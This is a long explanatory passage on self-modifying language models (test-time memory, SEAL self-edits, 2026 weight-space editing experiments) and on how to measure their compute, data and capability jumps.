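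In most of these systems, the changes don't last. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes another such design, states that typically "no persistent learning or skill acquisition carries over" once the memory is cleared, and so prefers the term "test time memorization". The small network in Sun and colleagues' layer starts each new text from the same weights. In practice, these weights function as part of the context rather than as part of the model's lasting weights. An investigator can confirm that the changes are gone by opening a new session.

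### Nested Learning and Hope

Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) have tried to fill the gap between weights that change at every token and weights that never change. In *Nested Learning*, they describe a network as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own speed. They argue that a transformer has only two speeds. Attention responds to every token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge stop changing when training ends.

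Their remedy is a "continuum memory system", a series of blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow ones remember for longer. When a fast block forgets something, the system can recover part of it from the others. Hope, their test model, combines these blocks with a self-modifying part based on Titans. According to *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the idea to images, this part consists of five linked memories. One stores content, two produce the keys and values, one sets the learning rate and one controls how much to retain, so how Hope learns changes along with what it has learned.

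Like the self-referential matrix, Hope computes part of its own update rule. The researchers chose the objective and the general form of the updates, and the signal for them again comes from the text.

Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on tasks including learning a new language, sorting items into a growing number of classes and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several recurrent designs, and Hope and Titans did better than Mamba 2 and test-time training layers at finding information in long texts. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results do not solve the problem of forgetting, though they suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it.

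Letting a network set its own learning rate is also risky. *VisionHOPE* reports that unrestricted self-modification was unstable on images, and that the model needed a limit on the size of its steps. This is not surprising, because a step that is too large damages the weights that choose the size of the next step.

### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, short for Self-Adapting LLMs, in which a language model writes a "self-edit", a piece of text containing training examples, training settings or both. A separate program then uses it to fine-tune the model, so the changes can outlast a session. The model decides what to train on, but people chose the rule for updating the weights, which is still gradient descent.

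Their main experiment tested whether a model with seven billion weights could learn the contents of short passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The model could answer such questions with the passage in its context but not reliably without it. The procedure had two loops, one inside the other:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
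2. Fine-tuning on this list produces an updated copy of the model.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and another model grades the answers against a key.
4. After several attempts at each passage, the original model trains on the self-edit whose copy scored best, so that it learns to write lists of that kind.

The first three steps teach a copy of the model the facts in one passage. The fourth, a simple form of reinforcement learning, teaches the model to write better study material. Zweiger and colleagues had tried two more elaborate forms and found them unstable.

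The final test used 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one version the model learned a single passage at a time, and in the other it learned all 200 in one training run.

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's list | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
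| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage itself hardly helped, which fits other evidence that models learn a fact poorly from a single exposure in training. Rewriting the passage first helped a good deal, and reinforcement learning added 7.3 percentage points when the model learned one passage at a time. The 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1 in that column means little, because it is about seven questions out of 974. The 4.4-point lead in the other column is more convincing.

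Zweiger and colleagues report that testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because it means fine-tuning and running a whole model. Other forms of reinforcement learning can often check an answer almost instantly. Each round used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three training runs per self-edit. Those 750 runs took about six hours on two H100 processors. The model was trained for two rounds, and further rounds brought diminishing returns.

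An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the two rounds used less than 10^20 FLOP. If the model was originally trained on ten trillion tokens, that training took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb, over four thousand times as much. SEAL's extra compute is small by comparison, but its extra data are harder to discount, because every passage was new material from outside and the rewards depended on questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues regard the dependence on such questions as a limitation, and suggest that a model might write its own while the passage is still in its context.

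SEAL shows that a model can learn to get more out of the same passage. This improves how it learns, which is a stronger result than memorising more text. But the facts still come from the passage, and the model could already use them when the passage was in its context.

### Training on a single puzzle

SEAL's other experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Its method came from Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who briefly fine-tune a model on each puzzle before it answers. Their program makes extra examples for this training by rotating, flipping and resizing the example grids. Each update is temporary and applies to one puzzle.

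People chose the settings in Akyürek and colleagues' version, while in SEAL's version the model chose them from a short list of options. It could turn four kinds of extra examples on or off, choose which tokens counted towards the loss, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

The model had only one billion weights. It solved none of the eight test puzzles with the examples in its context. When it picked settings before reinforcement learning, 20% of its attempts led to a right answer. Reinforcement learning on 11 other puzzles raised this to 72.5%. Settings that people chose reached 100%.

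Zweiger and colleagues selected these puzzles because training the model on examples it already has can solve them. The rise from 0% to 100% after a minute or so of this training looks very much like a jump, but it doesn't show how well the method works on puzzles in general. The 0% baseline is still informative, since it shows that a small model may learn from examples through its weights even when it can't use them in its context. SEAL's own figure, 29 successes in 40 attempts on eight puzzles, has a similar weakness. One fixed group of settings could solve all eight, so the model may have needed to learn only that one choice.

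### Why new learning destroys old learning

Zweiger and colleagues also applied self-edits in sequence to the same model and retested it on the earlier passages after each update. Its scores on those passages fell gradually but did not collapse over the eight updates. SEAL had no protection against catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw this problem in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer notes that it persists in large language models.

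Forgetting can happen even when a network has enough room for both old and new knowledge. For example, a model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its first task is to return 2 for the input (1, 1), and training from zero gives the weights (1, 1). Its second task is to return 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on this task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ has no effect on this input. The model now gets the second task right, but it returns 3 + 1 = 4 for the first instead of 2.

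The weights (3, −1) would have solved both tasks. Training didn't reach them because the loss no longer included the first task.

IBM sorts the usual remedies into three groups, and the same small model shows how each works.

**Replay** mixes old examples with the new ones. When trained on both tasks, the model reaches (3, −1) and makes no errors. But the old examples have to be stored or replaced with generated substitutes, and the system has to keep training on them. If half of every update is old material, learning takes twice the compute.

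**Regularisation** penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A well-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. In the example, both weights matter equally to the first task. If the penalty for changing them counts as much as the error on the new task, training stops at weights (2, 1), and the model returns 3 for the first task and 2 for the second. It has forgotten half of the old task and learned half of the new one. A large network does better when it has many weights that the old tasks hardly use.

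**Separate modules** store new learning in new weights. The model keeps the weights (1, 1) for the first task and gets another pair for the second, so the tasks don't interfere with each other. But the system grows with every task and needs a way to choose which pair to use. Transformer describes a similar division in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with little overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly.

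These remedies can work well in small, specialised systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, using five years of data on 25 product configurations. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining repeatedly is often impractical in such factories. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, including plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

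For large language models, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The fine-tuning method that preserved skills best in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also damaged the model's memory for unchanged facts. This method, a form of regularisation, evidently protects some kinds of knowledge much better than others. SEAL's test used eight updates, which is very few for a system that is supposed to learn every day. A self-modifying system that forgets may keep improving on its latest task while getting worse at others, and a test of the latest task alone would miss that.

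### What products do now

Transformer reports that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of December 2026, no leading AI model appears to update its weights from use while in service. The evidence is weak because it is mainly an absence of news reports, and a company could run such a system without announcing it.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* also treats such updates as missing from current models, and says that labs are throwing away their most valuable data. According to the piece, the labs are mainly betting that training models on millions of tasks with checkable results will produce general problem-solving skills. Optimists about this approach think weight updates from use may be unnecessary, because if a context window could hold six months of experience at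 a job, a model might learn the job without them.

Keeping the weights fixed also has practical benefits. Goodhart told IBM that modern AI "relies on static weights to build trust", since people expect a system that worked yesterday to work today. A model that learned continuously might behave differently for different users, which would make it harder to secure and keep consistent.

In January 2026 Datawizz (2026), which provides tools for specialised language models, announced a product called Continuous Learning. It collects a deployed model's outputs, users' corrections and later outcomes, such as whether a customer reopened a support ticket, and turns them into training data. Developers then train an update and test it against recent traffic before releasing it. The company describes "continuous" as configurable rather than always on. This is ordinary retraining with a better supply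 of data, because people decide when to retrain, the learning signal comes from customers and staff, and the weights stay fixed between releases.

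## Set the terms of the test: compute, data and the size of a jump

Whether a self-modification seems to need extra compute or data, and how large its gain looks, depends on what one counts. Someone who decides what to count after seeing the result can usually make it look impressive. So it helps to write down before the test which compute and data count, and how large a gain must be to count as a jump.

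### Counting the compute

In the timetabling example, the model tried its weight edit on ten thousand test drafts. Suppose it reached that total by writing 50 candidate edits, spending 20,000 tokens on each, and testing each on 200 drafts. We need to count four kinds of resource use separately.

| Cost | What the model did | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Learned from ten trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 |
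| Search for the change | Wrote 50 edits | 2 × 10^16 |
| Evaluation of candidates | Produced 10,000 test drafts | 2 × 10^17 |
| Each later answer | Same length as before | 2 × 10^13 |

Evaluating the edits takes ten times as much compute as writing them, so a report that counted only the writing would omit most of the compute used for the edits. The report should also include the compute for the original training, even though it has already been used. If a larger model wrote the edits, that model's training should be counted too, because the smaller model had help it could not have given itself.

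*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) counts a training step as three forward passes per example, two of them for the backward pass, to compare training with other methods. By this count, training on 1,000 examples five times uses as much compute as a search that runs the model 15,000 times without a backward pass.

Doing without a training run rules out one kind of computation but doesn't limit the total amount, so a system can skip training and still use more compute than before. In one of Yao's image-sorting tests, two methods did no backward passes, but the one that tried random weight changes used 62,000 forward passes, while the one that calculated the change directly used 1,250.

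The cost of later answers matters most when a system gets heavy use. Suppose a weight edit costs as much compute as 100,000 answers and adds nothing to each answer afterwards. A rival method costs nothing to set up but doubles the compute for every answer. After n answers, the edit has cost 100,000 + n and the rival has cost 2n. The two are equal at n = 100,000, and from then on the edit is cheaper. In general, if the edit costs as much as K answers and the rival multiplies the cost of an answer by m, the break-even point is

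n = K / (m − 1)

Yao found that putting four worked examples in every prompt multiplied the tokens per question by about 3.2 on average. Compared with that method, the same edit would have saved as much compute as it took to make once the model had given about 45,000 answers.

A school district that makes 500 timetables a year would take 200 years to reach 100,000, while a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would take less than two and a half hours. The calculation also assumes that both methods improve the answers equally, and that the edit still works when the developer replaces the model. It helps to fix the expected number of answers in advance, because the same edit can save compute for one operator and waste it for another. Even an edit that saves compute overall takes additional compute to make.

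### Counting the data

Judgements of a system's output should count as data, just as the text it learns from does, though people tend to overlook them. They include answer keys, users' corrections and test suites (sets of automatic checks on a program), and they count even if the system generated every example itself.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that gives an idea of how much such judgements can help. Haluptzok and colleagues trained a small model on a larger model's solutions to programming puzzles. The small model's score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when the solutions were unchecked, and to 38.2% when a Python interpreter had first removed the wrong ones, so more than half of the larger gain depended on the checking.

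Human labelling can take a lot of work that hardly appears in a compute total. Lightman and colleagues trained a model to check mathematical reasoning using 800,000 human labels on single steps. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the training used about 0.001% of the original training compute. At five seconds a label, people would have spent over 1,100 hours on the labelling.

Choosing among candidate edits also adds information, even though the model produced the candidates. Picking the best of 50 edits by test score provides up to log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits about the test problems. That is far less than a textbook provides, but it may be enough to settle which of several plausible rules is right, and a system that repeats the selection daily gets more bits each time.

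Choosing the edit with the best score also inflates that score. Suppose the model solves 52% of timetabling problems and none of the 50 edits makes any difference. If each edit is scored on 200 independent drafts, chance would give the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 50 would be about 60% on average. The problems used to choose the edit therefore can't also be used to measure its gain.

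There is a case for making the data condition quite strict. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using every combination of seven years' public model designs and seven years' public text collections. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better designs. Data quality may matter less for large models, as they acknowledge. But if roughly the same result holds more widely, a claim that accounts for compute but not for changes in data ignores a larger source of improvement than model design.

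### Compute-equivalent gain

Different changes improve different scores, and five points on one test may be harder to win than twenty on another. Compute-equivalent gain puts them in one unit, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues calculate it like this:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the change.
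3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach p* by training alone.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points to the timetabling score. The two-point rise from 52 to 54 then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(2/20), or about 1.26. If the two points were not luck, the edit was worth 26% more training, which would have used around 700,000 times as much compute as finding the edit did. Had the edit raised the score to 85, the gain would have been 10^(33/20), or about 45. The edited model would then perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold, although its recorded compute would have barely increased.

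Davidson and colleagues estimated this quantity for techniques applied to finished models up to 2023, using published results rather than new experiments. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 and many were above 20, while the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original compute. These models are old, but the estimates show what to expect from improving a system without retraining it from scratch.

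| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools | Over 20 on facts and maths | 0.1% | Unchanged | A search engine, a calculator and other tools |
| Asking for reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times | A few worked examples |
| An agent that searches over possible programs | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times | Results of running the code |
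| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times | Answers to 7,500 practice problems |
| Training on the model's own puzzles and solutions | Over 22 on a coding test | 0.04% | Unchanged | Verdicts from a Python interpreter |

The last column follows from their descriptions but is not part of their analysis. None of these techniques would satisfy a strict reading of "without more compute or data". The one in the bottom row comes closest, because its only outside information is an automated check of whether each program worked. Its gain is less impressive than it looks, though, because it was measured against a model with no special training for coding, and both models had a hundred attempts at each problem.

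A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training barely helps with the task. For one set of hard maths problems, Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1,200,000 from fine-tuning on cleaner data and taking a majority vote. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high. Gains are often limited to particular tasks. The tool-using model had a gain of over 20 on factual questions but none on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

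### The same change at a different scale

A compute-equivalent gain is usually quoted as a single number, which implies that a change worth a factor of five in a small model is worth the same in a large one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found little sign that the benefit of better algorithms depended on scale, and treated scale-dependent progress as negligible. More recent work has found that the benefit does depend on scale.

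Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured the extra compute needed to make up for each. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360, and 88% of that (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The other was a better way to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data.

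LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the compute levels of 2023, an early transformer's extrapolated advantage was 352-fold. A researcher who had tested transformers only at the smallest scale would have seen a useful improvement but greatly underestimated their advantage at larger scales.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the study projects the results all the way to around 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. Still, the direction of the finding matters here. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which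 better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a system on fixed hardware could invent a much better algorithm and gain almost nothing from it until the hardware grew. If the dependence is milder, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that the gain available at a fixed budget may be larger for those with larger budgets.

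Anyone quoting a compute-equivalent gain should therefore give the scale and the model used for comparison. For example, Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger modern transformers whose efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Multiplying separate gains together is also unreliable. The improvements in their experiments should have combined to a factor of 21.7 over LSTMs, but gave 7.9.

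### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in the history of technology, and its method works for AI too. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by the number of years that the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress:

jump in years = (new level − last level) / previous yearly rate − years elapsed

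AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100. It calls a jump "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to be meaningful.

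Subtracting the time elapsed prevents the common mistake of counting a return to trend as a jump. If the district's staff had stopped their usual improvements for three months, a self-edit that added twelve points at the end would only have caught up with the trend. But a rise from 52 to 85 in two weeks would be 33 points, or just over eight months of progress at the staff's rate. Subtracting the two weeks leaves a jump of nearly eight months.

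For AI in general, one possible yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year, up from about 8 before April 2024. Epoch AI's more recent data show a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024. At 15 points a year, a system that raised its score from 150 to 165 in an afternoon by modifying itself would have made a jump equal to one year of progress.

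Ordinary releases fall far short of that. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 seven weeks later. At 15 points a year, a gain of that size would take about eleven weeks, so the jump was about four weeks. Even that jump may not be real, because the 90% intervals for the two scores overlap (156.1 to 161.2 and 159.0 to 164.9). A single model's score on this index can't reliably show a jump of a few weeks.

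Under AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, a substantial jump would have to add 150 points. The best models gained about 36 points between March 2023 and June 2026, so that threshold would miss almost anything worth worrying about in AI. One year seems a more sensible threshold for this question, though any choice is partly arbitrary, and making it beforehand matters most.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 136.6 in September 2024, twelve weeks after the previous best score of 130.0. That put it about seven months ahead of the older trend of 8 points a year, but only eleven weeks ahead of the later trend of 15 points a year.

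The arrival of reasoning models is probably the nearest thing to a jump in the recent record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures. On three of them, reasoning models showed a one-off rise and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. But people built these models, using more reinforcement learning, and the models used more compute on each answer. The rise therefore does not show what a system can achieve by modifying itself with fixed compute and data. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

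The same conversion works for compute-equivalent gains. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the central guess, a change with a gain of 5 is worth about eight months of ordinary progress. It is worth about five months at the fiftyfold rate and more than two years at the twofold rate. Any estimate of how many years a gain is worth has the same uncertainty.

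### Scores that make steady progress look sudden

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which language models seemed to gain abilities suddenly as they got bigger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

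A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in ability could come from how the tests were scored. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how far each was from the right one, the sudden rise became smooth. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them more harshly.

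A simple calculation for the timetabling model reproduces the effect. Suppose a timetable has 50 lessons to place and counts as solved only if every placement is right. If the model gets each placement right with probability q, independently of the others, it solves the whole timetable with probability q^50. An edit that raised q from 0.98 to 0.99, correcting one placement in a hundred, would raise the share of timetables solved from 36% to 61%.

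Those 25 points are a real gain, because for many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A school can't use a timetable with one impossible lesson, and a computer attack that needs 50 correct steps fails if only 49 are right. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden rise in this score need not come from a sudden change inside the model. It is therefore useful to record the share of correct placements as well. If that share was rising gradually all along, the jump was foreseeable, and people could have prepared for it.

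Later work suggests that some sudden jumps may be real. Rosie Zhao and colleagues, in *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained the same networks many times from different random starting points. On some tasks each run either learned the skill or failed, with little in between, and making the network larger gradually changed the odds of success. A single run at each size could therefore show an abrupt breakthrough where the average over many runs would not. If a self-modification produces a large gain once, researchers should likewise repeat the whole procedure several times.

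The one-off rise that Epoch AI found is also hard to attribute entirely to scoring, because it appeared on a continuous scale of ability that draws on many questions of different difficulty. In Epoch's mathematics index, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns any number into a probability.

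### Late learning on the same data

Grokking is the other effect that can be mistaken for a jump, and the mistake is easier to make because the data stay the same. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in *Grokking* (2022), after training small networks to fill in the blanks in tables of arithmetic. One network memorised the half of the table it was trained on within about 1,000 steps, but did no better than guessing on the other half for roughly 100,000 steps. Its score on that half then climbed, and was nearly perfect by about a million steps.

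Grokking meets the condition on data but fails the one on compute by a wide margin. The network goes from useless to nearly perfect without any new data, but reaching the general rule takes around a thousand times as much compute as memorising the examples. Looking only at the data and the score would miss that extra compute.

Some of that compute may be avoidable. Lucas Prieto and colleagues argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) that, after memorising the examples, their networks lowered the loss mostly by becoming more confident in answers they already gave, which does not help with new problems. When the researchers removed that part of each update, the networks generalised much sooner. A system that found such a correction to its own learning rule would do better with the same data and less compute, as the title question requires. But people found this correction,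 and the tasks were tiny.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to large models, which usually see most of their training text only once or a few times. In *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou studied the training of a language model with seven billion weights and found that grokking occurs at different times for different groups of data. Many small delayed gains, spread over a long training run, would probably add up to a fairly smooth improvement.

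## Test a weight edit that the model wrote itself

In November 2026, three research groups reported that a language model had improved a neural network by writing new values into the network's weights, without a training step. Takehi and colleagues had a large model edit a much smaller one. Fan and colleagues had a model edit a copy of itself, starting from the same weights each time. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let each edited model write the next edit. Takehi and colleagues published a blog post and the others published preprints, so none of this work has been peer reviewed.

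### A large model edits a small one

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November. In its best-known experiment, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, Alibaba's open model with 0.8 billion weights. When reasoning about a maths problem, the small model tended to repeat itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. At the start, 85 of 96 answers hit that limit, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

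Astra could read and change the weights through Python. It could also run the small model, for up to 50 rounds, on practice problems from the training portions of two maths collections. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern that layers 15 and 19 were writing into their outputs. It then weakened the pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
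|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The Russian report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) notes that the small model generated text with the same settings before and after the edit. The gain in following instructions is reassuring because Astra had practised only on maths. Much of the improvement seems to come from the model now finishing its answers. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that seldom loops, the MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

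The gain also shrank sharply when the model picked its tokens by different rules, according to an analysis by Curtis Pyke that Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) cite in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Takehi and colleagues put their full logs and the edited networks online, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, so anyone can look into this further.

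The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. If each of the 50 rounds had produced 96 answers of the maximum length, running the small model would have taken 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP. The compute used to run Astra itself is unknown, since OpenAI does not publish the model's size, but it could easily be more than the small model used.

The experiment does not show a model improving itself with nothing added, however one defines the system. Either the system is the small model alone, which an outside expert edited, or it includes Astra and all the compute used to train Astra.

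### A model edits a copy of itself

Fan and colleagues removed the outside expert. Their main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, as both the editor and the model under repair. The edits went into a copy, so the editor reasoned with its original weights throughout. A session ran like this:

1. The model answers 256 practice maths problems. A program grades the answers and reports how many were right, how many ran out of tokens and how many of those ended in repetition.
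2. On each turn, the model briefly explains its thinking and takes one action. It can run code that reads or replaces weights. It can answer practice problems with the old weights, the edited weights or both. Or it can inspect its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer.
3. The session ends when the model has used up its 20 runs or its time. The edit it has saved by then is its submission, and it can withdraw by saving none.

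The software switched gradients off and blocked any code that called an optimiser (the program that applies training steps), so only the model's own code could set a weight. It also blocked edits that just multiplied a whole block of weights by one number, because these would act like a change in the randomness of the output.

But the researchers gave the model a lot of guidance. They told it to start with its wrong and unfinished answers and look for the components behind them. They also gave it a function that computes W − αuuᵀW, which shrinks the part of a weight matrix W's output that lies along a chosen direction u by a fraction α. For example, if the matrix would have produced (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the edited matrix produces (1.5, 4). Several of the model's edits took this form. So people supplied some of the know-how, as well as the reference answers to 3,000 practice problems.

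The limit of 20 runs allows more computation than one might expect, because each run, which Fan and colleagues call a forward pass, can produce up to 512 complete answers. Twenty runs could therefore produce up to 10,240 answers of up to 16,384 tokens each. That is about 1.7 × 10^8 tokens, which would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP.

That is still very little compared with the model's original training, which took about 180,000 times as much if it used ten trillion tokens. Fan and colleagues also report that each of the sessions behind the largest gains took a few hours on one processor. The edits therefore added almost no compute, but strictly speaking they did require more data, because the model needed answer keys to check which edits helped.

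### How the paired test works

Comparing two versions of a model on different problems is unreliable, because some problems are much harder than others. Fan and colleagues therefore had both versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. (A seed fixes the random choices a model makes as it picks tokens.)

Suppose there are m problems with n answers each. Let g⁰ be 1 if an answer from the original model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let g¹ be the same for the edited model. For each problem i, the test takes the average difference over its n answers:

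d_i = (1/n) Σ_j (g¹_ij − g⁰_ij)

The estimated gain, δ, is the average of these differences, and its standard error measures how far chance is likely to have moved it:

δ = (1/m) Σ d_i

SE = √[ Σ (d_i − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) ]

Suppose the timetabling model tries each of four problems twice. With its old weights it gets 2, 1, 0 and 0 attempts right, and with its new weights 2, 2, 1 and 0. The differences in success rate, d_i, are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the average gain is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.25/12) ≈ 0.14. The gain is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be luck, even though the model did no worse on any problem.

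The formula treats each problem as one observation because several answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Counting them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Any single answer is also weak evidence about the edit. Fan and colleagues found that the same weights and seed could give different answers on two runs, so an answer may change from wrong to right for unrelated reasons.

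### Why the model's own tests looked better

One session shows how far a model's own measurements can differ from a test on held-out problems. In practice, 80.5% of the model's answers hit the 4,096-token limit, and 96% of the answers it finished were right. The model concluded from this that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop.

The model then compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and removed the difference in layer 56. This edit made results worse, and in one test it turned one wrong answer right and six right answers wrong. Later the model tried layer 8, where it averaged the hidden states across 20 answers of each kind and removed only 5% of the difference. This edit did better in three paired tests, by 4 answers to 2, 6 to 5 and 14 to 4, and the model submitted it.

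In the model's own tests, the edit had raised accuracy by 7.3 points, from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 held-out problems with eight answers each, it raised accuracy by 1.1 points, from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The gap has two likely causes. The model had used some of its test problems to find the edit, which biases that test in the edit's favour. The held-out test also allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, so running out of tokens was less of a problem even before the edit. Either way, a district that relied on its timetabling model's own report could overestimate an improvement several times over.

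Fan and colleagues wrote down the question, the problems, the test and the threshold before they ran the held-out evaluation. For the significance test, they randomly flipped the signs of the 490 differences 100,000 times. Chance alone produced a gain as large as the observed one 3.8% of the time, just under their 5% threshold.

### Eight sessions from the same starting point

The larger gains came from a stricter procedure. When the model had an edit ready, the software tested it once on practice problems reserved for this test. The model saw the result and then decided whether to submit the edit. Fan and colleagues report that in the first eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted an edit three times.

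The best edit, from session 8, raised accuracy on the 490 held-out problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, or about 260 more right answers out of 3,920. It only added 0.5 to one stored setting, the time-step bias, in every linear-attention layer. The edit from session 2 reached 61.3%. For both edits, the probability of getting such a gain by chance was below one in 100,000.

Picking the best of the eight sessions slightly overstates the improvement. The smaller gain of 1.1 points and its 3.8% probability imply a standard error of around 0.6 points. If none of the sessions had any effect, the best would still appear to gain nearly a point by chance. That is far too little to explain a gain of 6.6 points, so the improvement is very probably real.

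The paper's claim that the model "keeps getting better" is less certain. The accuracy of the version in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell, but every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains do not build on each other. If session 8 had come before session 2, the same edits would have lowered the accuracy of the version in use from 63.8% to 61.3%. Three independent results of different sizes will come in rising order by chance one time in six.

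The typical session also gained much less than the best one. If a withdrawal counts as a gain of zero, the eight sessions averaged between 1.3 and 2.2 points. An operator who could run only one session should expect about that much on average, but would most likely gain nothing.

### Repairing a damaged copy

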